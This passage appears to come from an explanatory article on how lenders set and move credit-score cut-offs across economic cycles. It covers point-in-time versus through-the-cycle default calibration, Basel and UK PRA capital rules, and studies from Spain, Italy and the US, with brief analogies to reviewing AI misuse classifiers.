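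FICO's example also includes a default-rate limit of 6%, which corresponded to a score of about 680 in 2007–09. The default rate at 720 was half that, so 40 points roughly doubled the odds of repayment. If the same pattern held further down the scale, an applicant with a score of 640 had about an 11% chance of default in 2007–09, compared with about 3% in 2013–15. This estimate is rough because FICO groups the scores into 20-point bands.

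The recession may not explain the whole 80-point difference. FICO's pandemic article lists changes in lenders' approval policies among the things that shift the odds at a given score. A borrower who got a loan in 2007 with a score of 640 may have gone through quite different checks from one who got a loan in 2013 with the same score.

The 720 cut-off was also calculated in hindsight. A lender approving loans in October 2007 would have had to wait until October 2009 to learn their 24-month default rate. FICO recommends watching for early missed payments, which show trouble sooner than a full recalculation of the odds. A lender must also choose between estimates of risk under present conditions (point-in-time) and averages over good and bad years (through-the-cycle).

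Even a lender that spots a downturn quickly can apply a higher cut-off only to new applicants. Its existing loans to people who scored 640 in the good years also become riskier. FICO therefore suggests that in calm periods, lenders require applicants to have an expected default rate below 3% under normal conditions and below 6% under stress. The normal limit alone gives a cut-off of 640, but applicants need at least 680 to meet the stress limit, so the lender uses 680.

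This protection costs the lender profit in every calm year, because it turns away applicants with scores from 640 to 679 whom it would have accepted under its normal limit. In return, the riskiest loans on its books have a default rate of about 6% when a recession arrives, instead of perhaps 11%. Whether this is a good deal depends on how often recessions happen and how much profit the lender gives up between them, and FICO's example covers neither. The 6% only illustrates how much risk a lender might tolerate.

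FICO uses the example to sell its Resilience Index, a second score that ranks people by how well they are likely to cope with a downturn. In the 2007–09 data, a lender that applies the 3% limit to both scores accepts some resilient applicants with credit scores from 660 to 719 and rejects some less resilient ones with scores from 720 to 759. In the 2013–15 data, the index makes little difference to a lender that uses only the 3% limit. The case for the index therefore depends on how well it works in a downturn, and a downturn with different causes could hurt different borrowers.

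### Alternatives to a higher cut-off

Raising the cut-off for everyone is quick but crude. FICO's pandemic article describes it as a common first response to a sudden shock, and recommends that lenders move on quickly to separate changes for groups of borrowers likely to suffer more or less than the rest. One way to identify these groups is by how much unused credit they have. If the odds fell to a quarter of their previous level for people with little unused credit and stayed the same for everyone else, the lender in the table should raise its cut-off to 640 for the first group and leave it at 600 for the others.

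Lenders can also approve an application but offer a smaller loan. This limits the possible loss, but it does not necessarily make an unprofitable loan profitable, since halving a loan halves the profit as well as the loss. A smaller loan helps more if borrowers can keep up with the smaller repayments more easily. On credit cards, a lower limit may also stop people in financial trouble from running up a large debt before they default.

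Lowering card limits can reduce the risk from existing customers, which a new cut-off can't do. VantageScore says card issuers usually check their customers' scores every month and may cut limits when those scores worsen. The cut can lower a customer's score further, because the same debt takes up a larger share of the available credit. A lender that treats the lower score as new evidence of risk would be reacting partly to its own decision.

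Charging higher prices lowers the odds a lender needs to break even. If the lender in the table could earn $200 instead of $100 on each good loan, it would need odds of only 15 to 1 and could keep its cut-off at 600 throughout the downturn. But higher repayments may cause more defaults, and the safest applicants may find a cheaper loan elsewhere. The lender would then have worse odds than those in the table and might still have to raise the cut-off.

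Asking for more documentation, such as proof of income, can give lenders information that the score lacks, so they can refuse more bad applicants without refusing more good ones. US mortgage rules introduced in 2013 encourage such checks by excluding loans made without documentation from the category of "qualified mortgages".

The most drastic option is to stop lending to new customers. FICO says most lenders raised their cut-offs significantly during the Great Recession and some paused new accounts regardless of applicants' assets or past behaviour. In April 2020, early in the pandemic, Burrows wrote in *Effectively Scoring Credit Risk in Today's Economic Environment*, on the website of the credit bureau Experian, that lenders under severe stress often raise cut-offs for new loans or reduce limits on existing accounts. VantageScore likewise expected card issuers to cut limits over the following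 months.

These companies know the industry well, but all three were promoting scores they sell. Their accounts are decent evidence that lenders used these tools but much weaker evidence of how widely, since none gives the number of lenders or the size of the typical change.

### Lending standards in 2026

Central banks collect better data. The Federal Reserve's *July 2026 Senior Loan Officer Opinion Survey on Bank Lending Practices* covers 56 US banks and the US branches of 18 foreign banks. It reports a "modest" tightening of credit card standards in the second quarter, when 3 of the 45 US banks that issue cards tightened and the other 42 made no real change. The table gives the number of US banks that tightened or eased each policy.

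| Policy | Credit cards: tightened / eased (of 45 banks) | Car loans: tightened / eased (of 44 banks) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall approval standards | 3 / 0 | 3 / 5 |
| Minimum credit score | 2 / 0 | 1 / 1 |
| Loans to applicants below the score threshold | 1 / 0 | 3 / 0 |
| Interest rate relative to the bank's own funding costs | 2 / 0 | 4 / 4 |
| Credit limit | 2 / 2 | not asked |
| Minimum down payment | not asked | 1 / 0 |

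Few banks changed anything, but those that did used several of the tools above. For car loans, more banks changed their prices than their cut-offs. Three banks also became less willing to make exceptions for applicants below the cut-off, which tightens lending even if the cut-off stays the same. The survey counts banks and does not record how many points a cut-off moved, so it cannot show whether any bank moved its cut-off by the right amount.

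Every July, the Federal Reserve also asks banks how strict their current standards are compared with the range since 2005, a period that includes the Great Recession. It reports net shares, meaning the percentage of banks near the tight end minus the percentage near the easy end. In July 2026, the net share was at least 50% for credit cards to subprime borrowers, who typically have weak credit histories, but between 10% and 20% for cards to prime borrowers, who have stronger ones. Standards were generally easier than the midpoint of the range for commercial and industrial loans, but tighter for loans on commercial property. Banks were strict with some segments and relaxed with others at the same time, which they could not have done with a single cut-off for all borrowers.

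The October 2026 survey, which covers the third quarter, also found that banks tightened standards mainly for riskier borrowers. PYMNTS reports that banks tightened standards for consumers whose credit scores fell below the banks' thresholds. For business loans, banks left standards roughly unchanged for large and medium-sized firms but tightened them for small ones, according to a Chinese news report, 东方财富网's *美联储信贷调查：企业贷款需求转弱 消费信贷走强* (2026). Their main reasons for tightening were a more uncertain economic outlook and worsening conditions in some industries.

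Banks sometimes tighten lending more than they expected to. In the euro area, a net 5% of banks had expected to tighten business lending standards in the third quarter of 2026, but a net 9% did so, according to EconoTimes' *Euro area banks tighten business lending standards beyond expectations* (2026).

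## Point-in-time and through-the-cycle calibration

The lender in the last example raised its cut-off from 600 to 620 because it knew the odds of repayment had halved. If it had used odds averaged over good and bad years, it would have kept its cut-off at 600. Point-in-time calibration matches each score to the default rate expected under present conditions, usually over the coming year, while through-the-cycle calibration matches it to the average default rate over years that include both booms and recessions.

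Point-in-time and through-the-cycle calibration are both ways of estimating the probability of default. The highest probability a lender will accept is a separate choice. A lender that raises its cut-off score from 600 to 620 may have updated its estimates and kept its 3.2% limit, or it may have kept its old estimates and become less willing to take risks.

Suppose the limit stays at 3.2% and one year in five is a downturn. With point-in-time estimates, the cut-off is 600 in normal years and 620 in the downturn. With through-the-cycle estimates, an applicant who scores 600 has an average default probability of 3.8%, which is above the limit, so the cut-off is about 605 every year. On loans at that cut-off, the lender expects to make about $16 each in a normal year and lose about $64 each in the downturn, which breaks even over five years. But the cut-off is slightly too tight in normal years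 and much too loose in the downturn, so the lender would have earned more by moving it between 600 and 620.

Banks often sort borrowers into grades, which adds to the confusion. *Probability of default in IRB approaches*, by the UK bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), describes two extremes. In a point-in-time rating system, borrowers whose risk rises in a recession drop to a lower grade, and the default rate within each grade stays about the same. In a through-the-cycle system, borrowers stay in their grades and the default rate within each grade rises. Most systems fall somewhere in between.

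Under the PRA's rules, even the most point-in-time system must assign each grade a long-run default rate, averaged over the cycle. A borrower's estimated default rate can still quadruple if the borrower drops from a grade with a long-run rate of 1% to one with a rate of 4%.

### From a long-run probability to a severe year

A formula named after the mathematician Oldřich Vasicek converts a long-run default probability into one for a particular state of the economy. It treats a borrower's financial strength as the sum of two random influences:

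strength = √ρ × z + √(1 − ρ) × e

Here z is the state of the economy, which all borrowers share, and e is the borrower's own luck. Both follow a standard normal distribution. The correlation ρ determines how much the economy matters compared with luck.

The borrower defaults if strength falls below Φ⁻¹(PD), where PD is the long-run default probability and Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. Once z is known, only e is uncertain, and rearranging gives

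PD(z) = Φ[(Φ⁻¹(PD) − √ρ × z) / √(1 − ρ)]

Suppose a borrower has a long-run default probability of 2% and a correlation of 0.15, the value that international capital rules prescribe for residential mortgages. Φ⁻¹(0.02) is −2.054 and √0.15 is 0.387. In a severe year, with z = −2, the numerator is −2.054 + 0.775 = −1.279. Dividing by √0.85, or 0.922, gives −1.387, so the borrower's default probability in that year is Φ(−1.387), or 8.3%.

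| State of the economy (z) | How often a year is this extreme | Chance of default |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (good) | 1 year in 6 is this good or better | 0.4% |
| 0 (middling) | half of years are better, half worse | 1.3% |
| −1 (poor) | 1 year in 6 is this bad or worse | 3.5% |
| −2 (severe) | 1 year in 44 is this bad or worse | 8.3% |

The median year has a lower default rate than the average because a few very bad years pull the average up. In this model, the default rate is below 2% in about two years out of three. The borrower's chance of default in a severe year depends heavily on the correlation, and would be only 5.0% with a correlation of 0.05.

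The scorecard example worsened everyone's odds by the same factor, but the formula worsens them by a larger factor for safer borrowers. In the severe year, the odds of repayment fall by a factor of 5.2 for a borrower with a long-run default probability of 0.5%, 4.4 for one at 2% and 3.7 for one at 10%. If 20 points double the odds, these falls are worth about 47, 43 and 38 points. Shifting all scores by the same amount is therefore an approximation, though probably not a bad one given how uncertain the other inputs are.

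### Two probabilities for the same borrower

Banks need capital, meaning shareholders' money that can absorb losses, in proportion to the risk of their loans. Under the Basel Committee's internal ratings based (IRB) approach, an international standard, a bank can estimate default probabilities itself if its regulator permits. The bank must then put each long-run probability through the one-factor formula, with z set to about −3.09 to represent a one-in-a-thousand year. For the 2% borrower, the result is 17.6%. The capital requirement is the difference between 17.6% and 2%, multiplied by the share of the loan the bank would lose in a default.

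The formula already simulates a disastrous year, so a bank that entered a probability raised by a recession would count part of the downturn twice. This is one reason to use an average probability instead.

Under IFRS 9, the international accounting standard for financial instruments, a bank sets money aside for the losses it expects, based on present conditions and forecasts. Open Risk Manual's *Point-in-time versus Through-the-cycle* therefore lists IFRS 9 reporting among the main uses of point-in-time estimates, along with pricing, while it lists regulatory capital and underwriting (the decision whether to lend) under through-the-cycle. For most loans, IFRS 9 counts losses from defaults in the next 12 months, but for loans whose risk has risen significantly, it counts losses over the whole life of the loan.

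Suppose the 2% borrower has a $200,000 mortgage on which the bank would lose 20% in a default. The 12-month expected loss is about $160 in the good year and $3,300 in the severe one. For capital purposes, a bank that calibrates fully through the cycle would use a 2% default probability in both years.

### How much history an average needs

The Basel rules require at least five years of data, which is very little. In the one-factor model, the yearly default rate of a large group of borrowers with a 2% average default rate has a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. An average over five independent years would therefore have a standard error of about 1 point, half the 2% rate it is meant to estimate. There is a 42% chance that none of the five years would be as bad as z = −1, and a 50% chance that even a 30-year record would contain no year as bad as z = −2. Real records hold less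 information than the same number of independent years, because recessions often last more than a year and neighbouring years resemble each other.

UK rules deal with this by specifying what the history must contain. The PRA's *SS11/13 Internal Ratings Based (IRB) approaches* tells banks to estimate default rates over a representative mix of good and bad periods, rather than simply average the years they have data for. For UK mortgages, the mix must include conditions equivalent to those of the early 1990s. Banks should change the estimate when they have reason to think it is wrong, but should not automatically add each new year, since a run of calm years would lower the average.

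The choice of bad period matters a great deal. The PRA's *DP1/25* (2025), a discussion paper on mortgage models, reports that UK mortgage default rates peaked during the 2007–09 crisis at less than half their early-1990s level. It attributes this partly to falling interest rates and government support, which banks cannot count on next time. The trade body UK Finance (2025) objects that the early 1990s are a poor guide because mortgage lending has become permanently safer since. Both could be right, and data from before any such improvement cannot show how today's borrowers would fare in a similar recession.

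Where a bank has seen 20 or fewer defaults in a rating system and has no reliable outside data, the PRA expects it to use the upper end of a confidence interval for the default rate instead of its best estimate. If none of 1,000 borrowers had defaulted, for example, the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval would be about 0.3%, assuming that defaults were independent. Banks must also allow for the correlation between defaults that arises because borrowers share an economy.

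### What the UK's 30% cap limits

The PRA measures a model's cyclicality as the change in its average estimated default probability divided by the change in the actual default rate. If the actual rate rises from 2% to 4% and the average estimate rises from 2% to 2.6%, cyclicality is 30%. A pure point-in-time model would score 100% and a pure through-the-cycle model 0%.

The current rules set a 30% cap on how much cyclicality a bank may assume when it reconstructs missing history for a mortgage model. The PRA stresses that the cap was never meant to constrain how models actually behave.

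Most banks have no grade-by-grade records from the early 1990s, so they must infer the default rate in each grade. Suppose a bank's mortgages have a default rate of 1% in calm years, and it estimates from industry data that the rate would have been 4% in years like the early 1990s, which make up a fifth of the long-run period. A bank that assumed 100% cyclicality could claim that all the extra defaults would have come from borrowers dropping to worse grades. It would then leave the default probability for each grade unchanged, and its average estimate would stay at 1%.

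With the 30% assumption, at least 70% of the three-point rise must come from higher default rates within grades. That adds 2.1 points in the bad years, or 0.42 points averaged over the whole period, and raises the bank's average estimate to 1.42%. A cap of 50% would lower the estimate to 1.3%. A bank that overestimates its model's cyclicality therefore holds too little capital.

Models have turned out to be more cyclical than the PRA expected. In its 2025 paper, the PRA considers raising the cap, for example to 50%, or removing it, but sees a good case for keeping it because nobody knows how the newer models would behave in a downturn. Some UK Finance members wanted to keep the cap at 30%, others preferred 40–50%, and others wanted no cap. The PRA made no commitments in the paper and said that any changes would not take effect before the new Basel rules. *SS4/24* (2024), its statement on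 internal ratings under those rules, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### Accurate but procyclical

A bank that used point-in-time ratings would need more capital in a recession. Gordy and Howells (2004) explain in *Procyclicality in Basel II* that the capital requirement will respond to changes in borrowers' risk as long as the ratings do.

Suppose a recession doubles the average estimated default probability for a mortgage portfolio from 2% to 4%, and the bank would lose 20% of each defaulted loan. Under the Basel formula, the capital required per $100 lent rises from $3.13 to $4.68. A bank that held exactly the minimum before the recession would have to raise 50% more capital or shrink its lending by a third, just when investors are least keen to buy bank shares. If it lacked the capital to lend, it might refuse even applicants it expected to repay, so it would have a second reason to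 raise its cut-off, on top of the higher default risk. The requirement is procyclical because the recession would get worse if many banks did the same.

Banks can soften the effect by choosing safer borrowers as old loans are repaid. Gordy and Howells (2006) simulated a bank that did this and found less procyclicality than for a bank that did not. Goodhart, in *Discussant to M. Gordy and B. Howells*, asked where a bank would find all these safer borrowers in a recession. His objection is fair, especially if every bank is looking for them at once.

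Procyclical rules may still be better than rules that ignore risk. Repullo and Suarez (2013), in *The Procyclical Effects of Bank Capital Regulation*, built a model in which banks cannot always raise new capital and so hold some extra as a precaution. They compared Basel II, which introduced the IRB approach, with Basel I, whose requirements did not track the default risk of individual borrowers. In the model, Basel II was more procyclical but made banks safer and generally left society better off. If bank failures are very costly to society, though, the best requirements are higher and vary less over the cycle. These results come from theory, and how far they apply in practice depends on how hard it is for banks to raise capital in a recession.

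Through-the-cycle estimates avoid these swings but can be badly wrong in any given year. A lender that still rates a borrower at 2% in the severe year understates the risk by a factor of four. Credit rating agencies also aim for through-the-cycle ratings, and Altman and Rijken cite US surveys in which most investors thought the agencies reacted too slowly.

Point-in-time estimates are more accurate only if the lender knows the current state of the economy. Many so-called point-in-time estimates rely on recent default rates. If a severe year followed a good one, a lender using last year's rate would put the 2% borrower's risk at 0.4% when it was actually 8.3%, too low by a factor of about 20. The through-the-cycle estimate of 2% would be much closer. Point-in-time estimates are more accurate once a downturn is visible, or if the lender can forecast it.

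### Checking an average against a single year

A through-the-cycle estimate is hard to test. Suppose a bank estimates a long-run default rate of 2% for a large group of borrowers, and 3.5% of them default in one year. The estimate may be too low, or the year may have been a bad one. In the one-factor model, the chance of a default rate of 3.5% or more in any year is 16% if the true long-run rate is 2%, and 29% if it is 3%, so one such year is weak evidence for choosing between them. A forecast of 3.5% for that year is much easier to check, because with 10,000 borrowers, luck alone would rarely move the result by more than about 0.4 percentage points.

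In the Basel Committee's *Studies on the Validation of Internal Rating Systems (revised)* (2005), Erik Heitfield of the Federal Reserve argued that supervisors need to know a bank's rating philosophy before comparing its default probabilities with another bank's or with actual defaults. Two banks could give the same borrower different probabilities without either having made a mistake.

The PRA also worries that through-the-cycle mortgage models use few risk factors and are poor at distinguishing a recession from a lasting change in the quality of borrowers. If a bank relaxed its lending checks during a boom, a model designed to ignore swings in default rates could attribute the resulting defaults to the cycle.

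### Hybrids

In *Residential mortgage risk weights* (2017), the PRA settled on hybrid mortgage models, which respond partly to the cycle. The table shows what happens to the mortgage portfolio from the capital example when its actual default rate rises from 2% to 4%.

| Model | Average estimate after the rise | Capital needed per $100 lent |
|---|---|---|
| Through-the-cycle (0% cyclicality) | 2.0% | $3.13 |
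| Hybrid (30% cyclicality) | 2.6% | $3.66 |
| Point-in-time (100% cyclicality) | 4.0% | $4.68 |

The hybrid's requirement rises by 17% instead of 50%. But banks have struggled to build models with a chosen level of cyclicality, because the facts that best separate good borrowers from bad ones, such as recent missed payments, often change with the economy. Removing these facts makes a model steadier but worse at ranking borrowers, so the PRA doubts that banks could target a set level of cyclicality this way.

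Banks could instead recalibrate every few months to force cyclicality to exactly 30%. The PRA objects that estimates would then follow the latest default rate rather than the facts that predict default. The capital requirement would move by the intended amount, but the extra movement would not make the model better at predicting who defaults.

Another hybrid starts with a point-in-time model and multiplies its results by a "variable scalar" that brings them back to the long-run average. The scalar has to cancel the cycle's effect without cancelling a real decline in borrowers' quality. The PRA found that mortgage lenders could not separate the two well enough, and it expects them not to use scalars. For other loans, it won't allow a bank that uses this method to switch back to point-in-time estimates in booms, because the bank could then use averages in recessions and current estimates in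 booms, and always have the lower capital requirement.

### Current estimates with a smoother rule

A regulator can also leave banks' risk estimates unchanged and adjust the capital requirement instead. Gordy preferred this option, according to *Fed's Gordy criticises Basel II procyclicality adjustment*. Banks would keep their ratings and continue to publish their risk figures, but in a downturn the regulator could let them hold less capital than the usual minimum of 8% of risk-weighted assets. If risk-weighted assets rose by 50% because borrowers had become riskier, a minimum of 5.3% would require the same amount of capital as before. Investors could still see that risk had risen, which they couldn't if banks had smoothed their ratings.

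Basel III, the rules that followed the 2007–09 crisis, partly takes this approach. It requires banks to build up extra capital buffers in good times to draw on in bad times. A summary of Repullo and Suarez's paper by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2013) calls this a compromise between those who see procyclicality as a necessary evil and those who want to correct it explicitly. In November 2026, the PRA proposed a power to cut one buffer for large domestic banks to zero at once in a systemic shock. Banks would then have several years to rebuild it, with 12 months' notice of each stage, according to Financial News' *PRA proposes power to cut O-SII bank buffer rates to zero* (2026).

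A lender could smooth its cut-off in the same way. In the scorecard example, it could keep its estimates current but raise its limit from 3.2% to 4.5% during the downturn, which would put the cut-off at 610 instead of 620. It would lose about $40 on each loan at the cut-off, but unlike the lender with the fixed cut-off of 605, it would know about the loss. A lender acting alone has little reason to accept that loss unless it expects to profit from the same customers later. A regulator may have better reasons to encourage smoothing, because when many lenders tighten together, the damage falls mostly on people outside the banks.

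## What happened when lenders moved their cut-offs

A lender that follows the break-even rule tightens its cut-off when the odds of repayment fall and loosens it when they recover. Real lenders have often moved late, loosening most towards the end of booms, when many of their new loans would soon go bad, and tightening most after the losses had arrived.

Few lenders publish their cut-offs, so researchers usually infer them from how fast a bank's lending grew, how often it asked for collateral, or how it treated similar borrowers on either side of a rating boundary. Most objections to the studies below start from the imperfections of these substitutes.

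### Loans made in good years

Jiménez and Saurina (2006), in *Credit Cycles, Credit Risk, and Prudential Regulation*, used the Bank of Spain's register of every bank loan above €6,000 to compare banks' loan growth with their later share of problem loans between 1984 and 2002. Banks that grew quickly had more problem loans, but only about four years later. They estimate that if a bank always grew ten percentage points a year faster, its share of problem loans would eventually rise from the average of 3.9% to about 4.2%. Unusually slow growth did not bring a matching improvement.

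Jiménez and Saurina also followed individual business loans, with between 1.4 and 1.8 million observations in each test. Loans that a bank made while growing faster than its own average were more likely to default three and four years later, after allowing for the year, the region, the industry and the size and terms of the loan. When a bank grew one standard deviation faster than usual, the chance of default rose by 1.9%, which would turn a 5% chance into 5.1%. They call this effect low. Banks were also about 3% less likely to require collateral for each extra percentage point of economic growth.

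Fast loan growth doesn't always mean that a bank lowered its cut-off, since the bank may have opened branches in a new region or attracted different customers. The loan data end in 2004, before Spain's property crash, so they may understate the harm that loose lending does when a severe downturn follows.

Jiménez and Saurina think that in booms, bank managers worry too much about turning away good borrowers and too little about lending to bad ones, and that in recessions they do the opposite. In the threshold formula, this means giving false negatives too little weight in a boom. The four-year lag makes this mistake costly, because a loan made at the height of a boom is often still outstanding in the downturn that follows.

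One possible cause is that a bank's loan officers become worse at recognising bad loans. In *The Institutional Memory Hypothesis and the Procyclicality of Bank Lending Behavior*, Berger and Udell (2002) argue that officers learn this skill by dealing with the last batch of bad loans. Over time, some leave and are replaced by people who have never seen a bust, and the rest get out of practice. Supervision weakens too, because a bank judges its loan officers largely by how many of their loans fail, and in good years hardly any do. A team that reviews flagged AI conversations could have the same problem in a quiet period, when there are too few confirmed cases to show which reviewers are careful.

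Berger and Udell tested the idea on US banks from 1980 to 2000. They dated each bank's last bust to the year in the past ten when its reserves for bad loans were highest relative to its lending. Growth in business lending rose by about half a percentage point with each year after the bust, which adds 2.65 points after five years to an average growth rate of 6.5%. The result held for banks of every size, in both decades, and when they controlled for anything that affected all banks in the same year.

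The evidence on prices and stated policies is weaker. Small banks charged business borrowers about a quarter of a percentage point less after five good years, but large banks' prices hardly changed. Senior managers at large banks also didn't report easing their standards as time passed. Berger and Udell suggest that the easing happened at lower levels of the bank, without the managers intending it. That would fit their theory, but they didn't observe anyone forgetting. Banks might also lend more over time because they become more confident or more ambitious, and the tests control only imperfectly for a bank's financial health and the demand for loans.

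### A boundary that mattered most in the bust

Italian data allow a more direct comparison. Many banks there use a rating called the Score, which an outside agency calculates from the accounts of small and medium-sized firms. Firms rated 1 to 6 are "performing" and those rated 7 to 9 are "substandard". Banks can also see the continuous number behind the rating, so they know when a firm rated 7 is almost identical to one rated 6. The investors who fund the banks see only the classes.

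*Lending Standards Over the Credit Cycle* (Rodano, Serrano-Velarde and Tarantino, 2017) compared manufacturers just above and just below this line, using 253,000 funding contracts from 2004 to 2011.

| Period | Extra credit for firms just on the performing side | Extra interest for firms just on the substandard side |
|---|---|---|
| Boom (2004–07) | 8%, not statistically significant | up to 0.1 percentage points |
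| Bust (2008–09) | 31% | close to zero |
| Recovery (2010–11) | 20% | about 0.3 percentage points |

Banks loosened their terms gradually during the boom, which the boom average does not show. Early in the boom, firms just on the substandard side paid up to 0.6 percentage points more interest than those just on the other side, but this gap had disappeared by 2006–07. In the bust, banks cut the amount they lent instead of bringing back the higher price. Firms just on the substandard side got about a quarter less credit than near-identical firms on the other side.

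The risk of default had barely changed. Around 10% of firms rated 7 went bankrupt or fell behind on a loan within a year, and this share rose by less than one percentage point between the boom and the bust. On the hypothetical scorecard where 20 points double the odds, that rise would justify raising the cut-off by about 3 points.

Rodano and colleagues attribute the cut in lending to how the banks were funded. During the crisis, investors in short-term funding markets began to charge more to banks with many substandard loans, and the banks that relied most on this funding treated firms on either side of the substandard line most differently. Each bank may have acted sensibly, given what investors charged. But the firms that lost credit were no riskier than those that kept it, and firms on the performing side of the line invested up to 50% more during the crisis than those on the substandard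 side.

The comparison depends on firms near the line being alike. In most years they were spread evenly across it, but in 2008 they were not, possibly because some firms had manipulated their accounts to get a better rating. Manipulation seems unlikely, because the agency keeps its formula secret and firms just on the performing side had not revalued their assets more than others. A bigger worry is that firms on the performing side already produced about 20% more in the boom, when they got only slightly more credit. Rodano and colleagues attribute this to differences in lending early in the boom, but it could also mean that the two groups were not quite alike.

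### Scores that stopped meaning what they had

The Italian rating remained about as informative in the bust as in the boom, but US mortgage scores became less informative. Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, analysed millions of US mortgages made between 2004 and 2016. Borrowers who bought a home in 2004 had an average FICO score of 708, and 3.5% of them defaulted within two years. For 2007 buyers, the average score was 705 and the default rate was 11.8%.

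In FICO's car-loan example, every 40 points doubled the odds of repayment. At that rate, the fall in the odds was equivalent to a drop of about 75 points, but the average score had fallen by less than 4. Much of the difference came from the worsening economy. In the two years after the 2007 buyers took out their loans, local house prices fell by an average of 12% and unemployment roughly doubled.

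*The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) argues that lenders had also changed how they chose borrowers. The paper examines subprime mortgages that lenders had securitised, meaning sold on to investors in bundles. A lender that keeps a loan has good reason to find out things the score leaves out, such as whether the borrower's job is secure or the house valuation is inflated. Investors cannot verify this "soft information", so they pay the same for a loan whether or not the lender has gathered it, and a lender that expects to sell has little reason to gather it. As a result, the borrowers who get loans at a given score become more likely to default, although the score is calculated as before.

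Interest rates also suggest that lenders came to use much less information beyond credit scores and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. In 1997, those two measures explained only 3% of the variation in interest rates on new loans. By 2006, they explained almost 50%.

Rajan and colleagues then fitted a default model to loans from 1997–2000, when securitisation was less common, and applied it to later loans. It predicted too few defaults from 2001 onwards, and the errors grew as securitisation spread. They were largest for borrowers with low scores, small deposits or little documentation, about whom soft information is most valuable. As a check, they fitted a model to part of the earlier period and used it to predict defaults on loans from 1999 and 2000, and its errors averaged about zero.

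Falling house prices can't fully explain the error, because the model was already predicting too few defaults on loans made in 2001–04, when prices were rising. When Rajan and colleagues allowed for later changes in house prices and kept refitting the model to more recent loans, about half of the error remained. In the published version, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) add that lenders had an incentive to make loans that looked good on the characteristics investors could see, even when other facts suggested the borrower was a worse risk.

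Kiefer and Mayock object that models kept failing after this kind of securitisation had almost disappeared. Its share of new first mortgages fell from about 42% in 2006 to 2% in 2019. Kiefer and Mayock fitted a standard logistic regression to the loans from each year and used it to predict defaults in each of the other years. The table converts some of their errors for home-purchase loans into default rates.

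| Year of loans used to fit the model | Year of loans predicted | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2007 | 7.4% | 11.8% |
| 2007 | 2006 | 12.6% | 8.6% |
| 2007 | 2015 | 6.6% | 1.4% |
| 2015 | 2007 | under 2% | 11.8% |

A model only one year out of date could be badly wrong. The 2006 model's shortfall for 2007 was 37%, and 52% for refinanced loans. Adding the actual later path of house prices, interest rates and unemployment, which no lender could have known, cut these shortfalls to 12% and 32%. The random forest, a more flexible machine-learning method, usually did worse than logistic regression. Fitting the logistic model to a mix of good and bad years generally made it more stable, which is some support for using through-the-cycle data.

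These results show that a default model can fail without securitisation, but not that securitisation was harmless before 2007. They also don't explain why the earlier errors were concentrated among borrowers with little documentation. Both causes probably contributed. Kiefer and Mayock test only whether the models predict the right number of defaults. A model could fail that test and still rank borrowers well, in which case a lender could keep the score and move the cut-off.

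If lenders' own behaviour changes what a score means, label shift no longer holds and correcting for the base rate is not enough. Something similar could happen to a misuse classifier if a developer automated the decision and then stopped having people read suspicious conversations. The scores would be calculated in the same way, but nobody would catch the cases that only a human reader would notice.

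Economists have also argued over one cut-off, a FICO score of 620. In the mid-1990s, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy US mortgages, began cautioning lenders against borrowers below this score. If loans just above 620 default more often than loans just below it, one explanation is that loans above the line were easier to sell, so lenders checked those borrowers less carefully. Another is that lenders used 620 as a rule of thumb and checked applications below it more carefully, whether or not they planned to sell the loan.

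Under either explanation, the safer-looking borrowers turn out worse because they get less scrutiny, so default rates alone cannot show which explanation is right. Loans that lenders always meant to keep are a better test, since only the second explanation predicts a jump in defaults among them. The second explanation would also apply outside lending. If a misuse classifier sends requests above a set score to a second check, requests just below that score could contain more undetected misuse than those just above it that pass the check.

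### Tightening after the crash

Mortgage lenders became much stricter after the crisis. In FICO's *Is Consumer Credit Underwriting Looser?*, borrowers with scores under 620 account for roughly 18% of new mortgages in late 2006 and only about 4% between August and October 2012. But their share of new credit card customers rose from 9.1% in 2010 to 13.0% in 2012, and their share of new car loans stayed about the same from 2006 onwards. FICO suggests that car lenders could keep their lending steady because people need their cars to get to work and lenders can repossess them fairly easily, which means a false negative costs a car lender less.

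The mortgage figures show who got loans, but not where lenders set their cut-offs. Many homeowners were refinancing in 2012, and if they had good scores, they would have reduced the share of borrowers under 620 without any lender becoming stricter. But other evidence suggests that lenders did tighten. They considered the nearly 30% of US consumers with scores under 620 too risky for a standard mortgage, even with a deposit of 15–25%, according to figures from the property website Zillow cited in FICO's *Have mortgage underwriting standards become too strict?*. This was stricter than the published guidelines of the government-backed mortgage programmes.

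Old data could have encouraged lenders to be too strict. In Kiefer and Mayock's data, the average score of home buyers rose from 717 in 2009 to 737 in 2015, while the default rate fell from 3.8% to 1.4%. A model fitted to 2009 loans overpredicted 2015 defaults by 42%, even when given what actually happened to the economy. A lender that set its cut-off with such a model would have turned away borrowers whose risk was well within its limit.

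A low default rate does not prove that a cut-off is too tight, though. The lender would need to know how many of the applicants it refused would have repaid, and it can't observe that because they never got a loan. The Italian study avoids this problem by comparing equally risky firms, so it is better evidence of excessive tightening than the US averages.

Tightening can also make scores less reliable. *The government needs to know the score* (Analytics, 2011), by Douglas Samuelson, a former employee of FICO's predecessor, replies to two FICO staff who had recommended more aggressive tightening. Samuelson argues that in the boom, people who borrowed close to their credit limits were often bad at managing money, so scoring systems counted such borrowing against them. In the downturn, careful small-business owners also borrowed close to their limits, to keep paying suppliers while their revenue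 fell. Their scores dropped and lenders cut their credit, which left the businesses even shorter of money.

Samuelson accepts that a few lenders could have reduced their losses by tightening early. He thinks the damage came when most lenders tightened at once and caused defaults that would not otherwise have happened. If so, the base rate each lender was responding to depended partly on what the others did. The argument is plausible, but he offers no data for it and relies on his impression that much of the credit card and home equity borrowing before the crash financed small businesses.

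Evidence on the wider effects of tightening is mixed. *The impact of bank lending standards on credit to firms* (Ricci, Soggia and Trimarchi, 2023) found that when an individual Italian bank tightened by one standard deviation, growth in credit to firms fell by only 0.26 percentage points. But the study examined changes specific to single banks, and Samuelson's squeeze requires many lenders to tighten together. *Bank Lending Standards and the U.S. Economy* (Broadbent, Ennis and colleagues, 2024) uses US survey data to estimate that a general change in banks' standards for business loans moves national output by around half a percentage point after a year. That is large enough to affect default rates, but neither study tests whether credit scores were responsible.

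### Saving for the downturn in good years

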